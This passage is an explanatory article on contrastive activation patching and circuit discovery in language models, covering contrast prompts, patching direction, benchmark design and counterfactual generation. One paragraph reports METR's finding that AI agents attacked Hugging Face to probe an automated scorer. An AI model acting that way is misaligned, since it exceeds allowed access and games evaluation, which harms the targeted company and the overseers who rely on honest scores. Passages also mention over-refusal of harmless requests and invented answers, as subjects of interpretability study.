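In this example, the score is (2.6 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 5.6/7 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. The model gives "France" a higher logit than "Italy" once the score passes 3/7, or about 0.43, where the logit difference is zero.

Scores for different activations can overlap, so they needn't add up to 1. If patching an activation at "Paris" scores 0.8, patching a later one at the final token, "of", might score 0.9, because the later activation depends on what the model computed at "Paris". But replacing a layer's whole state at every token should give exactly 1, which is a useful check that the code works.

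Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts, such as a layer's whole state at one token, and then moving to smaller ones, such as individual attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

### Changing the relation instead of the city

The experimenter could instead keep Paris and change which fact about it the model must supply. One dataset in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* does this with prompts about a city's country, continent or language. For example, "Paris is on the continent of" should lead to "Europe". The original prompt, "Paris is the capital of", is one word shorter, so the experimenter might reword it as "Paris is in the country of". Both prompts then have six tokens if each word is one token.

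Suppose France's logit minus Europe's is +5 for the country prompt and −4 for the continent prompt. The experimenter again patches the activation at "Paris". Activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so those at "Paris" are identical in the two runs and copying one across changes nothing. The score is (−4 + 4)/9 = 0. Patching at the word "country" might raise the logit difference to +4.1, which gives a score of (4.1 + 4)/9 = 0.9.

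So an activation that restored 0.8 of the difference between France and Italy restores none of the difference between France and Europe. The results are compatible because the second experiment answers a different question, "Why France rather than Europe?" That answer would help a user who expected a continent, but not the one who asked about Italy.

### What the prompts have in common

As with the Merkel and Biden prompts, patching misses any part of the model that responds only to what the two prompts share, so negative results need careful interpretation. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied how the language model Gemma-2 2B picks up a task from a few examples. For instance, the model might see several countries paired with their capitals and then have to supply the capital of another country.

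Bakalova and colleagues made contrast prompts by replacing the words in the examples with random ones, keeping the punctuation and the number of tokens the same. They found that the model largely didn't need the punctuation to carry information about the task. They point out that this experiment can't show whether the punctuation helps the model recognise a list of examples, because both prompts had the same layout.

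They also varied how much the two prompts shared. At one stage, the model passes information from the answers in the examples to the place where it writes its own answer. Patching this information with activations from random words largely destroyed the model's performance, but the model still performed well when the activations came from other valid examples of the same task. The researchers needed both results to conclude that this stage passes on the task, such as finding a capital, and not the particular words.

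### The direction of patching

The experiment with Rome copied an activation from the original run into the contrast run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *denoising*, and they call the opposite direction *noising*. Denoising tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore the original behaviour, while noising tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain it.

The two directions can give very different results for the same activation. Suppose the experimenter copies the Rome activation into the Paris run, and the logit difference falls only from +4 to +3.3. This patch removes 0.7/7 = 0.1 of the difference, although the reverse patch restored 0.8. This could happen if the network carries the city's name along two routes, either of which is enough to produce "France". Restoring one route would then bring the answer back, but disrupting one would have little effect because the other still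 works.

If the network instead needs both routes, disrupting either one changes the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head isn't enough without the word "Peace".

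Real networks can fall between these extremes. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which, when one part of the model was disrupted, other parts made up for about 70% of its effect, so noising would still have shown about 30% of it.

When answering a user's question, noising has the advantage of starting from the run the user saw and moving it towards the foil. But it can miss a cause that has a backup, so it makes sense to try denoising as well.

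### Matched prompts, noise and averages

Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with matched prompts on 145 pairs of facts, using the language model GPT-2 XL. The effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but much more weakly with matched prompts. Across their tests, the peak with noise was two to five times as high. On sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk, noise also made one attention head look harmful on two of three measures, although earlier work had found that the head helps. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend matched prompts.

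Noise also causes a problem specific to contrastive questions, because a noisy prompt doesn't have the foil as its answer. To calculate a logit difference, Zhang and Nanda had to take the foil from the matched prompt. If we add noise to the word "Paris", we can still subtract Italy's logit from France's, but nothing in the contrast run favours Italy. The experiment then shows what the model gains from knowing the city, which is only part of what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Using an average over many cities instead of noise has the same drawback.

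In some cases, the second input comes with the question. *reward-lens* (2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score responses and often help to train language models. Reward model data usually pairs a preferred response with a rejected one to the same prompt. "Why did this response score higher than that one?" is therefore a bi-factual question in Miller's sense, and the two responses are the two inputs. When no such pair is available, *reward-lens* suggests replacing activations with zeros, but warns that this puts the model in an unusual state.

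### How a benchmark chooses the second input

In their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix the second input for every test item because, they explain, it largely defines the task. In one prompt, Nick and John have been at a car dealership together, and the model has to complete "Nick offered a nail to" with "John". To test circuits, they use a version in which *Bob* offers the nail. Nothing in that sentence favours John over Nick, and the benchmark lists no correct answer for it. The version in which John offers the nail is better suited to the question "Why John rather than Nick?", because its correct answer is "Nick". MIB includes this version too, but for a different set of tests.

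In the multiple-choice questions, few edits may suit a particular foil. In one question, the model is told that salmon meat is pink and must then pick its colour from A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink).

| Edit | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | The question is about a banana, which it says is pink | D |
| Colour | The question says yellow, and so does option D | D |
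| Position | "Pink" moves to C and "white" to D | C |
| Symbols | The options are 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Letters | The options are E, Z, F and L | L |

Of these five, only the position edit suits the question "Why D rather than C?" The noun and colour edits leave the answer at D, so they don't produce a foil. The last two change the answer, but nobody who saw the original options would ask why the model chose D rather than L.

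We could also get C by leaving the options alone and stating in the question that salmon meat is white. Patching would then also detect how the model reads the colour in the question, because the position edit keeps that colour the same but this edit does not.

A model can also answer the edited question incorrectly. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small language model, answered all the original colour questions correctly but only 52% of those with random letters. Gemma-2 2B's accuracy fell from 100% to 70%. For some of their tests, Mueller and colleagues therefore drop any pair in which the model gets either question wrong.

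MIB also combines edits to test what an activation represents. Suppose the contrast prompt has the letters E, Z, F and L and puts "pink" third, so its answer is F. The experimenter copies an activation from this run into the original run, where the answer is D. The model should now answer C, the third option, if the activation represents the *position* of the right option, or F if it represents the *letter*.

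Mueller and colleagues trained a method to find the part of an activation that represents the position. On easy science questions, its predictions in each model's best layer were right in 88% of cases for Gemma-2 and 84% for Llama-3.1. An experimenter who recorded only the logits for D and F could have missed this, because C is not the answer to either prompt.

### Token counts and automatic checks

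*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that automates much of this work. Several of its methods subtract one run's activations from the other's at each token, so both prompts need the same number of tokens, with the answer in the same place. If the prompts don't match, CircuitKIT can drop the pair or add neutral tokens to the question.

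Each of these options has a drawback. If a user asks why the model wrote "France" rather than "Malaysia", the obvious second prompt begins with "Kuala Lumpur", which is longer than "Paris". Dropping the pair leaves the user's question unanswered. Padding keeps the pair but adds another difference between the prompts. Some foils have no suitable second prompt.

Before it searches for a circuit, CircuitKIT can grade a dataset green, yellow or red. Its checks cover the following:

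- whether the two prompts have matching token counts, and whether their lengths fit the type of edit
- whether each answer is a single token
- whether the model answers correctly often enough
- whether the logit difference gives a clear signal
- whether the classes are balanced and the pairs are unique

If the user has no second prompts, CircuitKIT can write them. It can swap a name for another of the same type, replace a word, or reverse who did what to whom. These edits are meant to change the answer. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer. Seth and colleagues use these last two edits only to test whether a circuit still works when the wording changes. Such edits don't help find the circuit, because both prompts would have the same answer, and the software warns the user or stops if it detects such a pair.

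These checks can catch a badly built pair, but they don't check whether its foil is the one the user has in mind. An automatic name swap could change Paris to Madrid and pass every check. The experiment would then explain why the model wrote "France" rather than "Spain", even if the user had a different foil in mind. Users can avoid this by supplying their own second prompts and answers.

### Matching options by text or by letter

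Even when two prompts have the same number of tokens, the experimenter still has to decide which tokens correspond. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* patches the activation at the line break after each option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the right answer is "white", which has the letter A in the original prompt and B in the contrast prompt. *Content-aligned* patching copies the activation at the line break after "white" in the original prompt to the line break after "white" in the contrast prompt, to test whether the information stays with the text. *Symbol-aligned* patching copies the same activation to the line break after option A in the contrast prompt, where the text is different, to test whether the information stays with the letter.

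The researchers made contrast prompts by swapping either the letters or the texts of two options. In each case, they patched either the whole activation or only the direction that a simple classifier uses to tell whether an option is correct. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the right answer's logit.

| Model and contrast prompt | Direction, by text | Direction, by letter | Whole activation, by text | Whole activation, by letter |
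|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, letters swapped | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, texts swapped | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, letters swapped | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, texts swapped | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Matching the options by letter suggests that the "correct option" direction has a large effect on the answer, but matching them by text gives scores near zero. Someone who matched only by text might conclude that the direction has no useful effect. The scores may be near zero because "White" is the right answer in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one signal for "correct" with another. Matching by letter puts that signal after an option that is wrong in the contrast prompt, so the patch changes the signal there.

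The results for whole activations are less consistent. The paper reports that when the texts move, matching by text works much better than matching by letter. This is true of Llama (0.70 by text, 0.18 by letter), but in Qwen matching by letter works better (0.71 by text, 0.91 by letter).

The scores also use only the logit of the original answer, A. A patch that raised the logits of A and B equally would get a positive score without making A more likely relative to B. Answering "Why A rather than B?" requires the difference between the two logits.

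### Signs that the experiment has answered another question

The contrast run may not produce the foil. Given "Rome is the capital of", the model could write "the", perhaps as the start of "the Roman Empire". The logit difference between France and Italy might still be −3, so the experimenter should also check what the model writes.

A very small gap in logit difference between the two runs is another warning. If the experimenter changes the relation but still measures France against Italy, both runs are about Paris and favour France, with logit differences of perhaps +4 and +3.8. A patch that raises the second by only 0.1 would score 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which looks impressive but means very little. CircuitKIT treats a score as invalid if the gap is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

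The score can also be high when the model gives a third answer. Suppose the logits in the Rome run are 11 for Italy, 9 for Spain and 8 for France. A patch that only lowers Italy's logit by 5.6 changes the logit difference from −3 to +2.6, which gives the same score of 0.8 as before. But the model now answers "Spain", so the patch has removed the foil without restoring the fact. Recording the two logits separately, along with the model's new answer, would reveal this.

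The conclusion may also be about something both prompts share, such as the idea of a capital in the Paris and Rome experiment.

Finally, the experimenter can replace the second prompt with another that also leads the model to write "Italy". If patching then identifies different parts of the network, the first result depended on the choice of prompt as well as on the user's foil.

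## Why different contrasts give different circuits

Two contrast prompts that lead to the same foil can identify different parts of a network without either experiment being wrong. Suppose part of a model multiplies two internal numbers, *a* and *b*. Both are 1 in the original run, so the output is 1, and someone asks why it is 1 rather than 0. The experimenter picks one of three contrast runs that output 0, then restores *a* or *b* to its original value.

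| Contrast run | Output after restoring *a* | Output after restoring *b* | Output after restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the first contrast, *a* alone restores the output. With the second, only *b* does, and with the third, neither is enough alone. The model multiplies in all three cases and the outcome contrast is always 1 rather than 0, so the results differ because the input contrasts do. The first experiment holds *b* = 1 fixed and measures what difference *a* made, while the second does the reverse.

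Patching in the other direction doesn't remove this dependence. If the experimenter copies values from the first contrast run into the original run, only *a* affects the output, because *b* is 1 in both runs. With the third contrast, copying either 0 makes the output 0, so both numbers turn out to be necessary.

Researchers usually average scores over many pairs of inputs, which can hide the problem. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs use the first contrast and the other 10 use the second. On average, restoring *a* brings back 0.9 of the difference and restoring *b* brings back 0.1. A researcher who keeps only parts that score above 0.2 will report a circuit without *b*, although *a* and *b* play the same role in the model.

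Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make the same point formally by writing a component's importance as a function of the component, the original input and the contrast input. A score for a whole dataset is then an average over the input pairs the researcher collected, not a fixed property of the component.

### Telling three kinds of variation apart

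Two searches may return different circuits because they used different contrasts, as described above. But several circuits may also fit the same contrast equally well. For example, if a network computes *a* × *b* in two separate places and outputs the larger result, a circuit with either copy reproduces the output, so a search could return either. Finally, the scores may be noisy because the researcher estimated them from a limited sample.

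A few tests help to separate these possibilities:

1. Repeat the search with the same kind of contrast on new examples, to see how much circuits differ by chance.
2. Change the contrast and check whether the circuits now differ by more than that.
3. Test each circuit under the other contrast. Keep the original activations inside the circuit, replace everything outside it with activations from the other contrast run, and see whether the model still gives the original output.
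4. If a circuit fails, combine it with the other one and test again.

More data should reduce sampling noise, but it won't help a search choose between two identical copies. Those two circuits would also pass each other's tests in step 3.

In the multiplication example, a circuit containing only *a* passes with the first contrast, because the replacement value of *b* is 1. It fails with the second, where *b* becomes 0. So failing step 3 doesn't prove that the model used two mechanisms. A circuit with both numbers passes with all three contrasts, which suggests that each smaller circuit was part of one mechanism. This is weak evidence unless the combined circuit is small, since the whole network would pass every test.

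Makou and colleagues carried out most of these steps on 75 circuits from five language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The contrast prompts replaced the repeated part with random words. The researchers kept this design fixed but drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from less common to very common, and from a mixture. They ran three searches for each of these five word sets.

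Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In the largest model, circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands had 0.366. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models. Word frequency affected which connections the search chose, but even two searches within the same band differed a great deal.

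Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared for only one band and added them to a core that every condition shared. On average, these connections helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own band. Connections specialized for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. The researchers call this mismatch between where connections appear and where they help "phantom specialization".

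A test that could not detect real differences would give the same result, so they also trained small models to follow two different rules. The models learned to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to use a memorised pairing instead when given another. The same tests detected this difference.

Step 3 also depends on what counts as inside the circuit. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of each component they select, even those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits may seem interchangeable only because the test restored connections that the search had rejected.

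### Four contrasts in a protein model

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) varied the way of making a contrast, which the word-frequency experiment had kept fixed. The paper studied protein language models, which fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models fill in missing words. Some proteins contain the same segment twice, occasionally with mutations. A model can therefore fill a gap in one copy by using the other.

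To find the parts responsible, the researchers altered the copy without the gap. In a model called ESM-3, they compared circuits from four kinds of alteration:

- replacing each amino acid with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it
- replacing half of the amino acids with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling the segment
- hiding the whole segment

For each alteration, Pomerants and colleagues looked for a circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance. Similar substitutions gave the smallest circuits, although dissimilar ones gave circuits almost as small when the two copies were identical. The circuits from the other alterations largely contained these small circuits. Each circuit also performed comparably well when tested with the other alterations. They conclude that the choice of contrast affected a circuit's size more than the mechanism it identified.

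They also compared individual neurons for two of the alterations. With shuffling, they also found 83.29% of the neurons they had found with similar substitutions. The figure was 73.5% for neurons that responded to biological properties, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids.

Some of the neurons may be missing because of sampling noise. The researchers ran the main search on five random samples with the same kind of contrast. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in at least one circuit, only 3,394 appeared in four or more. Attention heads were much more stable, with 149 of 180 appearing in four or more.

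The circuits may differ in size because similar substitutions keep the chemical type of each amino acid roughly the same. On Lipton's account, a part that responds only to chemical type should then mostly drop out of the circuit. But Pomerants and colleagues think that similar substitutions are better at ranking the parts that detect repeats. The cross-tests support their view. If the small circuits had lacked something important, they should have done worse when an alteration also changed the chemical types.

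All four alterations make the second copy less useful, so they test almost the same thing in different ways. The two contrasts for "Paris is the capital of", a different city and a different relation, differed more from each other. The protein result is good evidence that the method of removing a piece of information may not matter much, but weaker evidence about what happens when researchers remove different information.

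### When the sentence template changes

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found much larger differences between circuits when they varied the wording. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to choose a verb that agreed with a singular or plural noun. The researchers identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts written from a set of sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups, so sampling noise can't be the main explanation for the differences.

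Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. However, the contrast prompt changes the first noun in some templates and the second in others, so changing the template can also change the input contrast.

This is true of the two prompts they use to show that a circuit can fail badly on another sentence. The score below is the probability of verbs that suit the original prompt minus the probability of competing verbs. The published table's caption names a different task, but the prompts and accompanying text are about verb agreement.

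| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
| Contrast | "The senator likes to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parents" |
| Score, full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Score, prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Score, the other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The first prompt's circuit has 712 connections and the second's has 754, with an overlap of 0.126. The second prompt's circuit works fairly well on the first prompt, but using the first prompt's circuit on the second prompt changes the sign of the score. Wu and colleagues say that the first prompt's circuit then pushes the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

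The borrowed circuit failed to transfer, but the scores don't quite establish that it made things worse. Because everything outside the circuit takes its value from the contrast run, a circuit that did nothing would give the contrast prompt's score. The comparison doesn't include that score, which is probably negative because "The teachers the parents" requires the other form of the verb. If it were −0.3, the borrowed circuit would have moved the model slightly in the right direction, whereas at −0.1 it would have made things worse.

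That failure isn't very surprising, because the model has to carry the grammatical number of "senators" past several other words, whereas "parent" is the last word of its prompt. Testing the two circuits together would help show whether they are parts of one mechanism. This is a single pair of prompts, so we can't tell from it how often borrowed circuits fail.

Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task such as verb agreement, since there are unlimited possible templates. This is less of a problem when someone asks about one output, because the prompt has only one wording. But it is a good reason not to answer that person with a circuit that researchers found using other sentences.

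### Noise in the scores

Circuits can change even when the template and the kind of contrast stay the same. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. The effects varied widely from sentence to sentence, and the faster methods that most researchers use added further error. The circuits also varied when the researchers redrew a dataset 100 times and repeated the search each time.

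Some of this error is avoidable. Patching thousands of connections one by one is slow, so EAP-IG, a popular method, estimates their effects. It moves the input gradually from the contrast to the original and records how sensitive the output is to each activation along the way. It then multiplies the average sensitivity to each activation by that activation's total change.

A simplified example from Wu and colleagues shows how EAP-IG can rank activations in the wrong order. As the input moves in three equal steps, one activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The output's sensitivity to it is 1, then 0, then 1. Its real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average sensitivity of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second activation rises by 1 at each step with a constant sensitivity of 1/3, so it contributes 1, which is also what EAP-IG calculates. EAP-IG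 therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although the first contributes less.

Wu and colleagues' alternative multiplies the change by the sensitivity at each step and adds up the results, which gives 2/3 and 1. When they repeated the search on new samples from one template, the circuits from their method overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. They did not consistently match the model's behaviour better than EAP-IG's circuits.

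### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Better estimates can't help if several circuits really fit the evidence equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to try every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

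The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Neither sampling nor the choice of contrast prompt can explain why more than one circuit worked, because the researchers tried every circuit and used no contrast prompts.

A circuit shows which parts are enough to produce the output, but not what each part does. For example, a circuit could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either. Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps like these. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

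They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. A match was perfect if changing the network's state there always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even intervening on the network's internal states didn't pick out a single algorithm.

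As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four functions.

The last result suggests that so many circuits pass partly because the task is simple. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the test is easy to pass. Larger networks are given harder tasks, but they also have more parts that can be combined into circuits. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that such networks are very different from large language models. They also point out that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments,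 and that one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### How far the comparison with counterfactual explanations goes

The loan applicant also had several true explanations, since she could have got her loan with more income or less debt. Similarly, the two one-sided contrasts in the multiplication example show that restoring *a* and restoring *b* each bring back the output under the right conditions, and someone who knows both facts understands more than someone who knows only one. The experimenter's choice of contrast selects one true answer from several, much as the bank's choice of distance measure does.

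The comparison fails when researchers use a circuit to describe how the model works. A counterfactual explanation concerns only the model's output for a different input, so running the model once is enough to check it. Two valid counterfactuals for the same model can't contradict each other. Researchers who present a circuit usually claim that the model relies on the circuit's parts to produce its answer. Reproducing the answer is weak evidence for this, as the 85 XOR circuits show. A list of all 85 would be much less useful than a list of ways to get a loan, because it wouldn't tell the reader which parts the network relies on.

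### Compatible circuits and rival ones

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, the circuits for *a* and *b* are compatible because they answer different questions. An account of which attention heads matter is also compatible with an account of what happens inside one of them, because the two describe the network at different levels.

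But the standard also counts some explanations as incompatible when both could be true. In the network that multiplies twice, one researcher might describe the first copy and another the second. If each claims only that their copy is enough to produce the output, both are right. Their claims conflict if each says that the network relies only on their copy. Both of these stronger claims are false, because the output stays at 1 when an experimenter disrupts either copy by itself.

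Other rival accounts are harder to tell apart. Suppose someone argues that the original model outputs the smaller of *a* and *b* rather than their product. For zeros and ones, the product and the minimum are always equal, so all three contrasts in the first table fit both accounts. A contrast run with *a* = *b* = 2 would distinguish them, because restoring *a* to 1 would give an output of 2 if the model multiplies and 1 if it takes the minimum.

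If real inputs produce only zeros and ones, the experimenter would have to set the activations to 2 directly. Whatever the result, the answer to why the model output 1 rather than 0 would be the same under both accounts.

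## Foils that no small change of input produces

In the experiments on capitals and names, changing a word or two produced the foil. Many questions people ask about chatbots are harder to study this way. Someone might ask why a model invented an answer rather than saying it didn't know, or why it refused a harmless request rather than helping.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described an invented answer in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Swapping the names is a small edit that produces the foil, but it doesn't show a user why the model didn't give the same reply about Karpathy.

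### Why a small edit may not help

Swapping the names changes the subject of the question as well as the model's behaviour. The same problem arises with refusals. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill the weeds on a patio, and the most similar request it accepts is about painting the patio. Patching between these two prompts would pick up every difference between weeds and paint, and most of those differences might have little to do with the refusal.

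An edit can also mislead when it keeps the question's subject. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that having Claude play a child makes its "I don't know" features more active, even when the model knows the answer. Adding "Answer as a five-year-old" to the question about Karpathy might therefore produce the foil, but the lack of that instruction poorly explains why the model invented a paper.

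The foil in these questions is a type of response that many texts would fit. "I don't know" and "I can't find a record of that" both count as admitting ignorance. The logit difference compares only two tokens, and a token such as "I" could begin either "I don't know" or "I believe he wrote". An experimenter could instead sample 100 responses to each prompt and count how many invent a paper and how many admit ignorance. This takes longer, but it measures the contrast the user asked about.

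Chatbots also usually choose each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If a prompt produces an invented paper 60% of the time and "I don't know" 40% of the time, a user who got the invented paper could get the foil, "I don't know", by sending the same prompt again. So if someone edits the prompt and then gets the foil, the edit may not be the cause.

The model's training may be part of the reason. According to the Anthropic researchers, the first stage of training encourages a model to guess plausible continuations, and later training teaches it not to make things up when it answers as an assistant. Editing the prompt can't undo either stage.

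AI agents act over many steps, so a small early change can lead to a completely different series of actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face seemed to do so mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, based this contrastive claim on a large but incomplete set of transcripts and messages, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though these were often unreliable.

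### Comparing sets of prompts

A researcher can instead compare many prompts at once. They collect prompts that the model answers and prompts where its response is some form of "I don't know", average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Averaging tends to cancel out differences between individual prompts. The subtraction gives a direction that the researcher can add to the activations in a new run to see whether the response changes.

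The sets must be balanced for this to work. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for questions about sport and −1 for questions about research papers, and the second is 2 for familiar names and 0 for unfamiliar ones. If each set contains equal numbers of sport and paper questions, the averages are (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the difference, (0, 2), reflects only familiarity. If all the familiar names come from sport questions and all the unfamiliar ones from paper questions, the difference is (1, 2) − (−1, 0) = (2, 2), and adding this direction would also push the model towards sport.

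To study the refusal about weeds, the researcher would need harmless requests that the model refuses and harmless requests on similar topics that it answers. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones would mix up harm and refusal, which the user wants to separate.

Balancing the topics doesn't separate properties that nearly always occur together, such as recognising a name and knowing facts about the person. The Anthropic researchers compared four prompts and didn't average over sets of them, but their comparison shows how an unusual case can separate these two properties.

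| Person in the question | Is the name familiar to the model? | Does the model know the answer? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Yes | Yes | Names his sport |
| Michael Batkin | No | No | Says it can't find a record of him |
| Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Apparently not | Names a paper he didn't write |
| Josh Batson | No | No | Says it can't confidently name a paper |

The researchers broke the model's activations into learned features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when the model answers a user. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. In the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers suppress them.

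Several of the "known" features were also active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. When they activated "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

So recognising Karpathy's name is probably why the model invented a paper instead of saying it didn't know. Comparing people like Jordan with people like Batkin couldn't have shown this, because in those cases the model can answer correctly exactly when it recognises the name.

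The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline.

A direction averaged over many prompts is also evidence about a more general question than the user's. It can show why a model tends to invent answers to a certain type of question, but a particular response may be an exception, so the researcher should test the direction on the prompt the user asked about.

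### Keeping the random choices the same

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the effect of changing a model or prompt from the effect of chance. They use a known trick that adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is then in the added numbers, or *noise*, so an experimenter can keep the noise the same while changing the model or the prompt.

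Suppose a response about Karpathy can begin with "One", which leads to an invented paper, or "Sorry", which leads to an admission of ignorance. An edit to the prompt changes the logits of both tokens.

| First word | Noise | Original logit | Original total | New logit | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3 | 1.0 | **1.3** | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Sorry | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | **1.1** |

With this noise, the edit changes the first word from "One" to "Sorry". If the noise for "One" had been 1.5, its totals would have been 2.5 and 2.2, and the response would have begun with "One" with or without the edit.

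The experimenter usually has only the finished text, so Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards to noise that could have produced it. For each token, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a total for the token that the model actually chose.
2. Draw a lower total for every other token.
3. Subtract the original logits from the totals to get the noise.
4. Add this noise to the new logits and pick the token with the highest total.

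Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a probability. In this example, the edit would have turned an observed "One" into "Sorry" about 25% of the time. Sampling new responses to the edited prompt would give "Sorry" about 55% of the time, but 40 of those 55 percentage points come from cases where the original prompt would also have given "Sorry".

The 25% figure assumes that the Gumbel method correctly describes how the model samples. Other methods can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, and no number of ordinary responses would show which method is correct. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend their choice mainly because the method is simple and has long been used in research on decision-making.

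They used the method to look for side effects of changes to a model. In one test, they edited GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then had the original model continue 500 unrelated Wikipedia sentences and worked out what the edited model would have written with the same noise. Ideally, the two sets of continuations would have been identical, but they differed by about 10–15% on a measure of how much editing it takes to turn one text into the other, even though this was one of the most precise changes they tested.

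On 75 texts that mentioned the Louvre and Paris, the edited model wrote Rome in only 54.6% of cases. Other details also changed. In one text, the founder of the Louvre changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. This may follow from the change of city rather than being a separate side effect of the edit, because each token depends on the ones before it and a pope is a more likely founder for a museum in Rome. Keeping the noise the same shows what the edit changed overall, but not which changes follow from the new city.

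### Comparing what responses mean

Keeping the noise for each token the same can be unhelpful when a token's meaning depends on the situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. Suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion instead, but option 2 in the lion's list is to face the animal. Ravfogel and colleagues' method makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose "2" before, even though hiding was the cautious choice.

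Pona and colleagues instead label each action by its meaning, here "cautious" or "courageous". From the agent's choice with the bear, they infer how likely it would be to act cautiously with the lion, then divide that probability among the cautious options in proportion to their usual probabilities. Suppose the agent would normally run from the lion with probability 0.3, hide with probability 0.2 and face it with probability 0.5. If its choice with the bear raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.8, the new probabilities are 0.48 for running, 0.32 for hiding and 0.2 for facing the lion.

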